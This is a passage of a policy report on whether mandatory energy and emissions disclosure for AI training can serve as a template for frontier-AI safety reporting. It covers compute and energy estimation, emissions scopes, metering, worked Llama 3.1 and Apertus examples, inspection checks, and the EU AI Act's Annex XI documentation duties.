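# Mandatory Energy Disclosure for AI Training as a Template for Safety Reporting

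## Energy reports, safety reports and the question of a shared template

Energy disclosure rules for artificial intelligence (AI) require the companies that build AI models, or the owners of the data centres that house them, to report their electricity use or greenhouse gas emissions. Safety reporting rules require some of the same companies to report whether their models could help someone do severe harm, and how they tested for it. Safety reporting for AI is only a few years old, while energy and emissions rules are older and have a record of compliance, evasion and enforcement. Legislators who write safety rules might therefore borrow from energy law, if the two subjects are similar enough.

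### Training runs, power and energy

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, software shows the model text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this billions of times. A training run is the computation that produces the weights, usually on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that recent training runs for frontier models, the most capable of the day, take about 10^26 FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, that many would take about 400 million years.

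What counts as part of a training run is less clear than the definition suggests. Before the final run, a developer trains trial versions, tests ideas that fail and abandons some models. At OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, the three developers Ostrovsky compares, final runs took less than a quarter of research and development computing. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of law in eleven jurisdictions, cites an estimate that final training made up 5.7% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2024, against 64.5% for research and development. So two honest companies could report training energy figures that differ several-fold just because one of them counted the experiments.

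Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. It is measured in watts, while the total energy used over a period is measured in watt-hours. By 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI, the largest training runs drew more than 100 megawatts (MW) and many runs lasted more than 100 days. A run that drew a steady 100 MW for 100 days (2,400 hours) would use 240 gigawatt-hours (GWh), roughly a year's electricity for 23,000 American homes.

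Three things set the power that a run needs:

power = training compute ÷ (chip efficiency × duration)

Efficiency here means operations per unit of energy. Multiplying both sides by the duration gives energy = training compute ÷ chip efficiency. If a developer spreads the same run over twice as many days on half as many chips, the power halves and the energy hardly changes. Grid operators need to know the power because they have to build lines and plants for the peak, while anyone adding up emissions needs the energy. Compute per frontier run has grown four- to fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's figures, while the efficiency of leading chips has improved by 40% a year and runs have grown longer. Power has therefore grown about 2.2-fold a year and, on the same figures, the energy of the largest run has grown about threefold.

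The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate a training run's compute, if a rival knows how much energy the run used and can guess which chips it ran on. This is one reason developers treat energy figures as business secrets.

### From electricity to emissions

Graphics processors use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the rest goes to other computing equipment, cooling and losses. Operators measure non-computing overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google reports a fleet-wide average PUE of 1.09, meaning that overhead adds about 9% to the computing load, according to *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026).

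Accountants calculate emissions by multiplying the kilowatt-hours used by the carbon intensity of the supply, which is the weight of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. The hypothetical 240 GWh run would cause 24,000 tonnes of emissions on a fairly clean grid, at 0.1 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and 120,000 tonnes on a dirtier one, at 0.5 kilograms. A gap this large is realistic, since carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between regions of the grid, according to Watershed, a company that sells carbon-accounting software.

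The accountant must then choose between two ways of counting emissions. The location-based method uses the actual mix of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the company's clean-energy contracts. If the developer in the example had contracted for enough wind power to match all 240 GWh, its market-based emissions could be zero while its location-based emissions stayed at 120,000 tonnes. Both figures would be correct under the usual rules, so a reader learns little from either one unless it is labelled with the method used.

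Those usual rules come mostly from the GHG Protocol, an accounting standard developed by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. It sorts a company's greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products, including those from manufacturing equipment and business travel. The Protocol's Corporate Standard requires companies to count Scopes 1 and 2 and lets them decide whether and how to count Scope 3.

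Emissions from training an AI model can fall under different scopes even when the chips, the model weights and the amount of electricity used are identical. If a developer trains the model in its own data centre on grid electricity, the emissions are Scope 2. If it burns gas in its own turbines on the site, they are Scope 1. xAI, for example, installed gas turbines in Memphis to power the data centre where it trained Grok 4. If the developer rents computing from a cloud company, the emissions from the electricity normally fall under the cloud company's Scope 2 and the developer's Scope 3, and the Corporate Standard lets the developer leave Scope 3 emissions out of its report.

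### Three levels of reporting

Scopes sort emissions by source. A law must also set the level at which figures are reported, and three levels are common. Company-level reporting gives one total for a whole company, facility-level reporting gives a figure for one data centre, whatever runs inside it, and model-level reporting gives a figure for one named AI model.

A regulator cannot work out the energy use of individual models from a facility's figures, even good ones. A data centre may run several models alongside ordinary web services, and a meter at the gate cannot separate them. Ebert and colleagues give the example of two data centres that report identical emissions, although one runs efficient search software and the other runs models that work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which use vastly more energy per query. A training run can also span several facilities.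 Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data centre campuses at once, and no single facility's report would contain the whole of such a run.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation is

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to act or carry out AI research without human help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so an impressive skill does not qualify by itself. Testers therefore have to specify a harmful outcome and the kind of person who might cause it, then measure what the model adds to the tools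 that person already has.

In one study in the guide, researchers asked people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Some could use a frontier AI model, and others had only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. Odds differ from probability, so if one in ten of the internet-only group had succeeded, about one in three would have succeeded with the model. The study measured whether people could write a protocol, not whether they could carry it out. In a separate trial, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed the multi-stage task. CSIS presents the two results together, and a reader who saw only one would get a quite different idea of the danger.

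Specialists call comparisons of this kind human uplift studies. Developers' reports far more often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers put to the model and score. A benchmark score depends on the questions, the grading and elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. Developers usually publish the results in a "model report" or "system card" when they release a model. These documents vary so much that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Their checklist covers the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and how well humans do on the same questions, among other things. The checklist grades only the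 reporting, so a company could in principle score well by clearly describing a poor test.

### Who wants the results

Regulators want evaluation results because they may need to act on them, for instance by proposing further tests or tighter safeguards. Customers who build products on a model want to know what it might do if misused. Rival developers can learn from a new risk that a competitor discovers, but they would also like to know how the competitor trained the model.

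*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) tries to satisfy these readers by varying what each receives. Government would receive everything, including the architecture, data and compute of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive risk assessments, incidents, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards, though developers would have to contribute reports to receive any. Kolt and colleagues concede that it is hard to decide what to share with rivals when a technique that makes a model safer may also be part of what makes it perform well.

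Attackers may also read these reports, and a detailed account of a weapons-related test might point them to useful questions or the prompts that got the most out of the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes between telling others that a system poses a global risk, which can benefit everyone, and sharing methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities, which could be sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in their place.

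Energy figures have their own audience. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), a paper on the lack of transparency about AI's environmental impact, names organisations choosing which AI services to buy, policymakers who lack evidence for regulation, and anyone who wants to hold developers to their sustainability goals.

### Why energy rules might serve as a template

Energy and safety reporting rules both apply to a small number of large developers and cover the same training runs. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that developers of frontier models disclose each model's expected capabilities and risks, along with the location of the computing cluster and its main source of energy. The EU AI Act likewise puts energy use and evaluation results in the same annex.

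Industry also raises some of the same objections to both kinds of report. Good figures take staff time to produce, and developers regard them as commercially sensitive. Ebert and colleagues answer the trade-secret objection for energy by pointing out that consumption depends on too many undisclosed factors, such as model design, batch sizes and cooling, for a rival to work out any of them. But their answer concerns the energy used to respond to users' queries. The calculation is simpler for a training run, so the objection is stronger there.

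Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for training compute, modelled on the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005. He argues that regulators can verify compute much as they verify emissions at a smokestack, because cloud providers already meter, log and bill it. He also acknowledges a limit to the analogy, which is that "compute is not harm." Emissions under the EU scheme have fallen by about 47% since it opened, but the scheme also caps and prices them, so the fall is weak evidence for what disclosure achieves by itself.

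*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a different lesson from the energy industry, about what companies know privately. From the 1960s to the 1980s, oil companies modelled global warming. ExxonMobil's researchers projected it with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called the science uncertain. AI developers likewise know more about their models' risks than outsiders do. The report concludes that independent assessment should accompany transparency, with allowances for intellectual property and the national security risks of disclosure.

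### Six questions for any disclosure law

Laws on such different subjects are easier to compare if a reader asks the same six questions about each.

1. Who must report? Legislators usually draw the line with a number. The EU requires reports from data centres of 500 kilowatts or more. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. Any such line gives companies a reason to split their work into pieces that fall below it.

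2. What quantity must they report? It may be kilowatt-hours, tonnes, a test score or a written judgement, for a model, a facility or a company. The method belongs to this question too, since location-based and market-based tonnes are practically different quantities.

3. To whom? A figure may go to a regulator in confidence, to business customers, or to the public.

4. Who checks it? Sometimes nobody does. Elsewhere a regulator inspects, or the company pays for assurance, an independent party's formal opinion on whether a reported figure can be relied on. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, so a measurable quantity and an official test do not guarantee an honest number.

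5. What happens on default? A company can file late, file nothing, leave a field blank or file something false, and a law may punish some of these and overlook the others. The size of the fine matters, and so does whether anyone has ever had to pay one.

6. What did companies do in response? They may comply in full, report the least that the wording allows, sue, or change the conduct that the law was really aimed at. Kolt and colleagues count safer practice by developers among the main goals of reporting, and a filing cabinet full of punctual reports would not show that a law had achieved it.

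## How the energy of a training run is measured and checked

Electricity for a training run enters the data centre at the grid connection, passes through backup batteries and distribution units, and reaches the servers, where the chips use most of it. An operator can put a meter at any of these points. A meter near the grid connection covers more of the equipment the run needed, but it also counts electricity used for other work in the building. The measured energy therefore depends on where the meter is, even if every meter is accurate.

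### Where to put the meter

The innermost meters are sensors on the chips. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which do much of the world's AI training, have sensors that software can read easily. These sensors don't measure the rest of the server, and most of its other components have no sensors.

A server meter measures the energy used by everything inside the server. The operator attaches a power distribution unit that measures what each server draws, then adds up the readings for the servers used in the run. Meta trained its largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, on up to 16,384 chips, with eight in each server, so the operator would have about 2,048 readings to add. A meter further upstream, on a rack or on the backup battery system, works just as well if it covers only the servers the developer was using. The facility meter records the energy used by the whole building, including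 cooling, power losses and other tenants' use.

Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, compare these levels and recommend that regulators ask for server-level figures. They argue that chip sensors substantially understate the total. A facility meter's reading, even in a data centre that only trains one model, combines the effects of the developer's choices, such as model size and code quality, with the efficiency of the building. They would have the developer report server energy and power usage effectiveness (PUE) separately. They would allow estimates only where nobody has measured, because a company with good meters may prefer an estimate that reveals less. In a 2023 industry survey they cite, 66% of data centres could track power at least by rack, but only about a third could track it for individual servers. They assume that the largest developers can already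 measure individual servers, since electricity is one of their main costs.

Multiplying server energy by PUE gives only a rough estimate, because PUE can vary within a single site. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) uses monitored electricity data from Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The machine's newest section, with 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips, has a PUE of 1.21, but the paper's totals for the whole machine imply a PUE of 1.36. Applying the whole-machine figure to a model trained on the new chips would overstate its energy by about 12%.

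### The formula and its weak term

Most published figures come from a calculation and not from a meter:

energy = chips × average power × hours × PUE

emissions = energy × grid carbon intensity

Developers usually multiply the number of chips by the hours they run to get chip-hours, so 1,000 chips running for 10 hours make 10,000 chip-hours. Job-scheduling software logs these, and they are normally the most reliable part of the calculation.

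Average power is the weak part of the estimate. Many developers use the chip's rated maximum, which is 700 watts for an H100. Ebert, Alder and colleagues treat this as an upper limit for the server because chips rarely run at full power, but the French data suggest that it isn't a safe limit. Dividing the monitored electricity by the chip-hours that researchers used gives 0.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per H100-hour for servers and storage, and 0.90 kWh with cooling and power losses. Some of that electricity went to storage and idle chips, which also have to be accounted for.

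A better formula has a separate term for the rest of the server. The appendix to *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), a paper on small models, assumes 600 watts per H100, adds 30% for processors, memory and networking, and multiplies by a PUE of 1.08. That comes to 0.84 kWh per chip-hour, fairly close to the French figure.

### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated twice

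A model card is the documentation page that a developer publishes with a model. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* card, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, covers the whole Llama 3.1 family. For the 405B model Meta lists 30.84 million H100-hours, 700 watts per chip, 8,930 tonnes of location-based emissions and zero tonnes of market-based emissions. It gives no energy total, but a reader can work one out:

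30.84 million chip-hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

Dividing the tonnes by the energy gives a carbon intensity of 0.41 kilograms per kWh, which Meta does not state either.

The second route starts from training compute. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a figure of 3.8×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) for its 405-billion-parameter model. Outsiders can check that number with a standard approximation, which counts six operations per parameter (a single weight) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is about 3.8×10^25.

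An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, according to the hardware list in Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*. No training run gets near that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic is called utilisation, and Meta reports 38% to 43%. At 40%, each chip does about 396 trillion useful operations a second:

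3.8×10^25 ÷ 396 trillion = 96 billion chip-seconds = 26.7 million chip-hours

26.7 million chip-hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 18.7 GWh

This is 13% below the first answer, mostly because the compute figure counts only useful arithmetic, while the chips stay reserved when a job crashes. In one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unplanned, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta reports that more than 90% of elapsed time went to effective training. If the share was exactly 90%, the compute route gives 29.6 million chip-hours, within 4% of the card's figure.

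The two calculations agree well on chip-hours, but both assume 700 watts per chip, so their agreement doesn't confirm that figure, which is probably too low. The Llama run would have used 27.9 GWh at the French supercomputer's 0.90 kWh per chip-hour, or 26.0 GWh at the 0.84 kWh from the other formula. Both totals are at least 20% higher than the card implies.

Meta describes its power figure as the peak capacity of each chip "adjusted for power usage efficiency", but 700 watts is exactly the chip's rated power, with no visible adjustment. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, Hugging Face user mrchrisadams (2024) asked Meta about this after the card's methodology link led to a paper that appeared to be about Google. Another user suggested Meta's earlier paper on Llama 2, in which Meta acknowledged leaving out networking, cooling and the non-GPU parts of the server.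 If Meta also left these out for Llama 3.1, that would explain the low figure.

### The same exercise on an open Swiss model

*Apertus* (2025) describes a language model that Swiss researchers trained on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss national computing centre. Each Alps module combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, and the paper assumes an average draw of 560 watts per module. The table repeats both calculations for the 70-billion-parameter version, using the H100's peak speed for each module's GPU because the two GPUs are of the same generation.

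| | Llama 3.1 405B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported training compute | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 6.74×10^24 FLOP |
| Reported chip-hours | 30.84 million | about 6 million |
| Assumed power per chip or module | 700 W | 560 W |
| Energy from reported chip-hours | 21.6 GWh | 3.4 GWh |
| Energy from compute at 40% utilisation | 18.7 GWh | 2.7 GWh |
| Energy total the developer published | none | about 5 GWh |

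The published 5 GWh is nearly 50% more than the reported 6 million chip-hours would give. The paper explains that the 6 million leaves out failures, downtime and the time spent loading weights. The 5 GWh is instead based on a somewhat hypothetical run of 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which the developers think a realistic run would need once the system was working properly.

Estimating energy from compute works less well for Apertus than it did for Llama. Apertus's logged chip-hours imply a utilisation of about 32%. An inspector who assumed 40% would get an energy figure a fifth below the one calculated from those hours and barely half the published one. Meta's two figures matched as well as they did partly because Meta had published its utilisation. Without that number, an inspector should expect to catch a fivefold error but miss a 30% one.

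Simulation can't yet fill the gap. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a mathematical model of AI computing clusters, estimates 39.1% utilisation for Llama 3, which is within Meta's reported range. But it assumes an efficiency of 42% and deducts a little for communication between chips, so the estimate mostly reflects that assumption.

### What the figure can leave out

The reported energy can depend more on what a developer counts as part of the run than on how the energy is metered. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the next model in the Swiss series, reports about 2 million chip-hours, or 1.1 GWh, for the production runs the developers logged. That total excludes post-training, evaluation, idle reservations and ablations (trial runs that remove or change one component to see its effect). The developers were allocated 9 million chip-hours for the whole project, which they convert to 5 GWh.

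The share that goes to experiments varies widely. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, on an Arabic model that used an older generation of chips, puts early research at 10.7 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the main training at 41.6 MWh, so experiments added about a quarter. At OpenAI, experiments far outweighed final training, according to the estimates in the previous section. For Llama 3, Meta describes using test runs of between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP to choose the model's size. Even the largest took less than a three-thousandth of the final run's compute, but Meta does not report how many test runs it did or how much compute it used on ideas it abandoned.

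Post-training turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant by training it further on good answers and human preferences. This stage is a problem for the compute check in particular, because it uses so little of the chips' capacity. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training an open model took about 250,000 chip-hours, of which post-training took about 4,000, at a utilisation well below 10%. An inspector who estimated chip-hours from the compute used in post-training, assuming 40% utilisation, would find only 800 of the 4,000. This error hardly matters for EngGPT2, since post-training was under 2% of the total, but it could hide much of the energy use of a developer that does a large part of its training at this stage.

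Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Meta fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 models on more than 25 million synthetic examples. Generating them used energy, but the model card reports only the time spent training. A developer can fairly call this work inference (the running of a finished model) and leave it out of a training report. A rule that covered only training would then miss this energy, however carefully the developer measured.

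Finally, a training run's carbon footprint can include emissions from making the hardware. Léobet and colleagues put the footprint of training Lucie 7B, a small French open model, at 21 tonnes, with 46% coming from equipment manufacturing and minor items such as leaking refrigerant. That share also depends on the electricity grid and on how long the equipment is assumed to last. France's electricity caused only 21.7 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. At the intensity implied by Meta's model card, the same equipment would account for about 4% of the total. Léobet and colleagues also spread the emissions from making the servers and chips over ten years. Using five years instead would raise the manufacturing share for the same training run from 46% to 55%.

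### How thousands of tonnes become zero

Meta's model card for the Llama 3.1 family reports location-based emissions of 11,390 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero. Meta says it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020, so market-based emissions would also have been zero for a run ten times as large.

So the market-based number reflects Meta's energy purchasing and gives no information about the training run. According to ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*, a summary of the Llama 4 model card, Meta reported 1,999 tonnes of location-based emissions for that model and again reported zero market-based emissions.

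Location-based tonnes are better, but they also depend heavily on geography. By Meta's figures, using 21.6 GWh emitted 8,930 tonnes, but the same electricity would have emitted about 470 tonnes in France. Apertus used 5 GWh, but it ran on Swiss hydropower, so its emissions would be close to zero by either method. A regulator who wants to know how much electricity a run consumed should ask for kilowatt-hours. The developer can also report tonnes and state the grid factor. Anyone can use that factor to convert kilowatt-hours to tonnes, but few could work out the kilowatt-hours from tonnes alone.

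### How far outside estimates can err

People outside a company often have less information than Meta published, and their estimates can be wrong by a large factor. In 2019 Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that Google researchers' automated search for a better language-model design had caused about 284 tonnes of emissions. Journalists reported this as the lifetime emissions of five cars. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put the real figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

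About a factor of five in the overestimate came from the equipment. Strubell and colleagues had assumed ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, while Google had used its own more efficient chips in a more efficient building. The remaining factor of nearly 19 came from a misunderstanding of the method. Google's search had tested its candidate designs on a small model, but Strubell and colleagues had calculated the energy as if every trial were full-sized. The mistake was reasonable given what Google had published, and only Google had the records needed to correct it.

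*Hugging Carbon* is a much larger attempt at the same task. Wang and colleagues estimated the training emissions of 5,227 models on Hugging Face, all with more than 5,000 downloads. They sorted them into three tiers by how much the developers had disclosed:

- In Tier 1 the hardware and either the chip-hours or the compute are known, and the calculation is much like the Llama one above.
- In Tier 2 only the compute is known, and a statistical fit to the Tier 1 models supplies the rest.
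- In Tier 3 there is at best a parameter count. The estimate comes from the model's size or, failing that, from the average of similar models. About half of the repositories fell here, though they account for only 7% of the emissions.

The total came to about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 40%. To test the method, Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with the emissions that developers had disclosed for 292 models. After they trimmed the extreme errors, the median error was 32%. Their estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure for 74% of models and within a factor of three for 82%. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, against Meta's 8,930, and 1,010 tonnes for the earlier Llama 3 70B, against Meta's 1,900.

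These results are weaker than they look, because Wang and colleagues treat the disclosed figures as correct, but only 15 of the 5,227 models came with a figure for electricity use. Many of the other disclosures are presumably calculated from chip-hours and rated power, as Meta's are, so the test partly compares two estimates that rest on the same assumptions. If both leave out the energy used by the rest of the server, they will agree even though both are too low.

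Their breakdown of the uncertainty has a similar problem. They attribute 66% of it to compute, 27% to hardware and overheads, and 7% to the grid, but these shares mostly follow from the errors they assumed for the three factors, which were 30%, 20% and 10%. When independent factors multiply, each contributes to the uncertainty roughly in proportion to the square of its error, and the squares alone give 64%, 29% and 7%. The 10% for the grid also seems optimistic, because the training location was disclosed for only 54 of the models.

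A regulator who borrows the method should also avoid its main formula. Utilisation appears in both the power and the time, so it cancels out. This amounts to assuming that a chip working at 40% of its peak speed draws 40% of its peak power, but part of a chip's consumption doesn't depend on its workload. The procedure in the paper's appendix doesn't have this flaw because it uses a fixed average power.

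Even so, *Hugging Carbon* is useful to a regulator because it suggests that a short list of mandatory fields would make outside estimates much more accurate. When hardware and compute are disclosed, an outsider's estimate is usually within a factor of two. When Wang and colleagues tested their method without those details, using only the parameter count, the grid and the chip family, the median error rose to 99%.

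### What an inspector can check against

The easiest way to check a reported energy figure is to compare it with the minimum the hardware would need. At its peak speed and rated power, an H100 does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule, so a run of 3.8×10^25 FLOP on such chips needs at least 7.5 GWh. An inspector could reject any lower claim without visiting the site. Evaluation results, which a later section covers, have no comparable minimum.

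Wang and colleagues used checks of this kind to clean their data, and threw out 46 of 338 disclosed figures, or roughly one in seven. Each check takes a few minutes. One rejected figure was 5,380 tonnes for an Nvidia model with 7 billion parameters. Applying the Llama method to the compute that Nvidia disclosed gives less than one tonne. Another developer had reported 0.04 grams for a text-moderation model, which corresponds to running a single chip for about one second. These look like mistakes rather than fraud, and the Nvidia figure no longer appears on the model's page.

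Arithmetic can also expose smaller problems. The Noor study lists its chips, processors, hours and PUE. Those inputs give 12.2 MWh for early research, but the study reports 10.7 MWh. The lower figure is consistent with counting one processor per server instead of the two the study describes. An inspector can ask about such a discrepancy only if the developer has to file the inputs along with the result.

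If a developer understates its compute and its energy use by the same proportion, the two figures will still agree, so comparing them will not reveal the understatement. A developer might well want to do this if a law applies only above a certain number of FLOP. An inspector therefore needs records held by someone other than the developer.

Electricity bills are the obvious records to check a developer's figures against, as the utility has no reason to help the developer misreport. A bill covers a whole site, so it sets a ceiling on the energy of the runs reported there. Those runs, plus everything else on the site, must add up to what the utility sold. A company that burns gas in its own turbines will have a gas bill instead. Power readings taken every few seconds might reveal more. Meta found that when all its chips paused together, for instance to save a run's progress, power use across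 the data centre could change by tens of megawatts. Large training runs should be quite visible in such readings, though the readings would not show which model was training.

The number of chips a company has bought limits how many chip-hours it could have used. Meta's cluster had 24,000 GPUs, which can supply at most 576,000 chip-hours a day, so the 30.84 million hours on the model card would have taken at least 54 days. If Meta had claimed to finish in 30 days, the inspector would know that something was missing. The check is loose because delivery records show only what a company could have computed and miss any chips it rented.

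If a developer rented its chips, an inspector could work out the chip-hours used by dividing the cloud invoice by the contract price per chip-hour. EngGPT2's developers did the reverse, estimating the cost of their run at €500,000 by multiplying 250,000 chip-hours by an assumed price of €2. Converting hours to energy is harder. Ebert, Alder and colleagues believe that cloud companies can already track power, but note that they don't report it to customers. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 comes closest to fixing this, because it requires data centre operators to tell each customer every year how much energy is attributable to that customer. Ebert, Alder and colleagues would extend the duty to cloud providers across the EU and to those based abroad, although they admit that it would often be hard to enforce abroad.

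## The EU AI Act: energy use and evaluation results in one annex

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that release certain AI models in Europe to keep a technical file on each one. *Annex XI* of the Act lists what the file must contain. Section 1 covers all these models and includes a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Section 2 covers only the most capable models and adds a detailed description of "evaluation strategies, including evaluation results". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both duties, and the same maximum fine applies to each. Any difference in how the two duties work in practice is therefore likely to come from the subject matter, the drafting or the regulator's priorities.

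### Which models need a file

The duties fall on a model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, even if that company is based elsewhere. They apply to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because "wide" is open to interpretation, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a numerical test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained only to transcribe speech would not count, even with ten times that compute, because it can do little else.

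The Act places extra safety duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries such risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10^25, is well over this line, and the Swiss Apertus 70B, at 6.74×10^24, is under it. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the line or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to know this early because they allocate computing before a run starts, according to its question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

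Energy already plays a small part in this safety classification. The Commission can also designate models as having systemic risk, and under Annex XIII of the Act it can use training energy as one proxy for training compute. *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, suggests that this gives providers an extra reason to keep energy use low. The incentive is probably weak, because the presumption at 10^25 FLOP depends only on the number of operations, and switching to more efficient chips reduces the energy used but not the operations.

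The Commission's guidelines explain in some detail how to count compute. They describe one method based on chips and hours and another based on the model's design, much like the two calculations for Llama in the previous section. They accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A recital of the Act adds that training compute includes the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning. Neither the Act nor the guidelines give comparable guidance on counting energy.

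### The energy fields, one by one

A provider can write its file in any format. Many large ones use a form from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 to explain how a company can comply. The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all general-purpose models, and Safety and Security is for models with systemic risk. The Transparency chapter contains the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has these fields for computing and energy:

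| Field | What the provider enters |
|---|---|
| Training time | The period measured, in calendar days and in chip-days |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures |
| Compute method | How the provider measured or estimated it |
| Training energy | MWh, to two significant figures |
| Energy method | How the provider measured or estimated it, or which data a cloud or hardware supplier has not supplied |
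| Inference compute | FLOP for a benchmark task, to two significant figures |
| Inference method | The task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and the hardware |

The training energy field is less exact than it looks. Rounding to two significant figures changes an entry by at most 5%, but the choice of method can change it more. For Llama 3.1 405B, a provider could enter 2.2×10^4 MWh using the chips' rated power, or 2.8×10^4 MWh using the consumption measured at the French supercomputer. Both entries would be acceptable if the provider described its method. The developers of Apertus could have entered 3.4×10^3 or 5.0×10^3 MWh, depending on whether they counted failures and downtime. The Form does not specify where energy must be measured or whether abandoned experiments count toward the total.

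The missing-data option exists because many developers rent their computing. Ebert, Alder and colleagues point out that the AI Act imposes no direct duties on cloud companies or data centre operators, so a provider may have no legal means under the Act to get meter readings from them. A provider that cannot estimate its energy use has to say what kind of information it lacks. This should rarely happen, because Annex XI allows estimates based on the computing resources used, and a company that pays by the chip-hour knows how many hours it bought. The AI Office would have good reason to question a large developer that left the field blank.

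For an inspector, the Form's best feature is that it lists compute, chip-days and energy together. An official who obtained all three could use the consistency checks described in the previous section to catch at least those figures that are several times too high or too low.

### Who may read the figures

Nobody outside the company sees the energy figure unless the AI Office requests it. According to the Form, such a request will state its legal basis and purpose. National authorities have to request the figure through the AI Office. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, receive other parts of the documentation but not the energy fields. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document.

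Ebert, Alder and colleagues criticise this secrecy because it removes any pressure from customers and campaigners. Of the three audiences described at the start, only policymakers can benefit from the energy figures, and only if the AI Office requests them. A buyer cannot use Annex XI to compare the training energy of two models.

The Act also exempts many open-source models from the documentation duty. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. Under the guidelines, the provider must also not charge for the model, and a licence that excludes commercial use does not count. None of these conditions involves energy. Ebert, Alder and colleagues call this gap unwarranted, because open models are exempted on the grounds that their developers have already disclosed the important information.

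The exemption covers some of the developers who disclose the most. Apertus 70B is below 10^25 FLOP and has an open licence, so its developers could probably claim the exemption, yet they published an energy estimate and explained it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need a file even if its licence qualified.

Fine-tuning raised another problem of scope. Ebert, Alder and colleagues worried in 2024 that a small firm making minor changes to someone else's model would become a provider and have to report its own energy use. The guidelines largely remove that worry by treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Even then, the company has to document only the modification. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP,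 which few companies could afford.

### Whether the duty covers energy from use

Annex XI refers to the "energy consumption of the model". Readers of the Act disagree about whether this includes inference as well as training.

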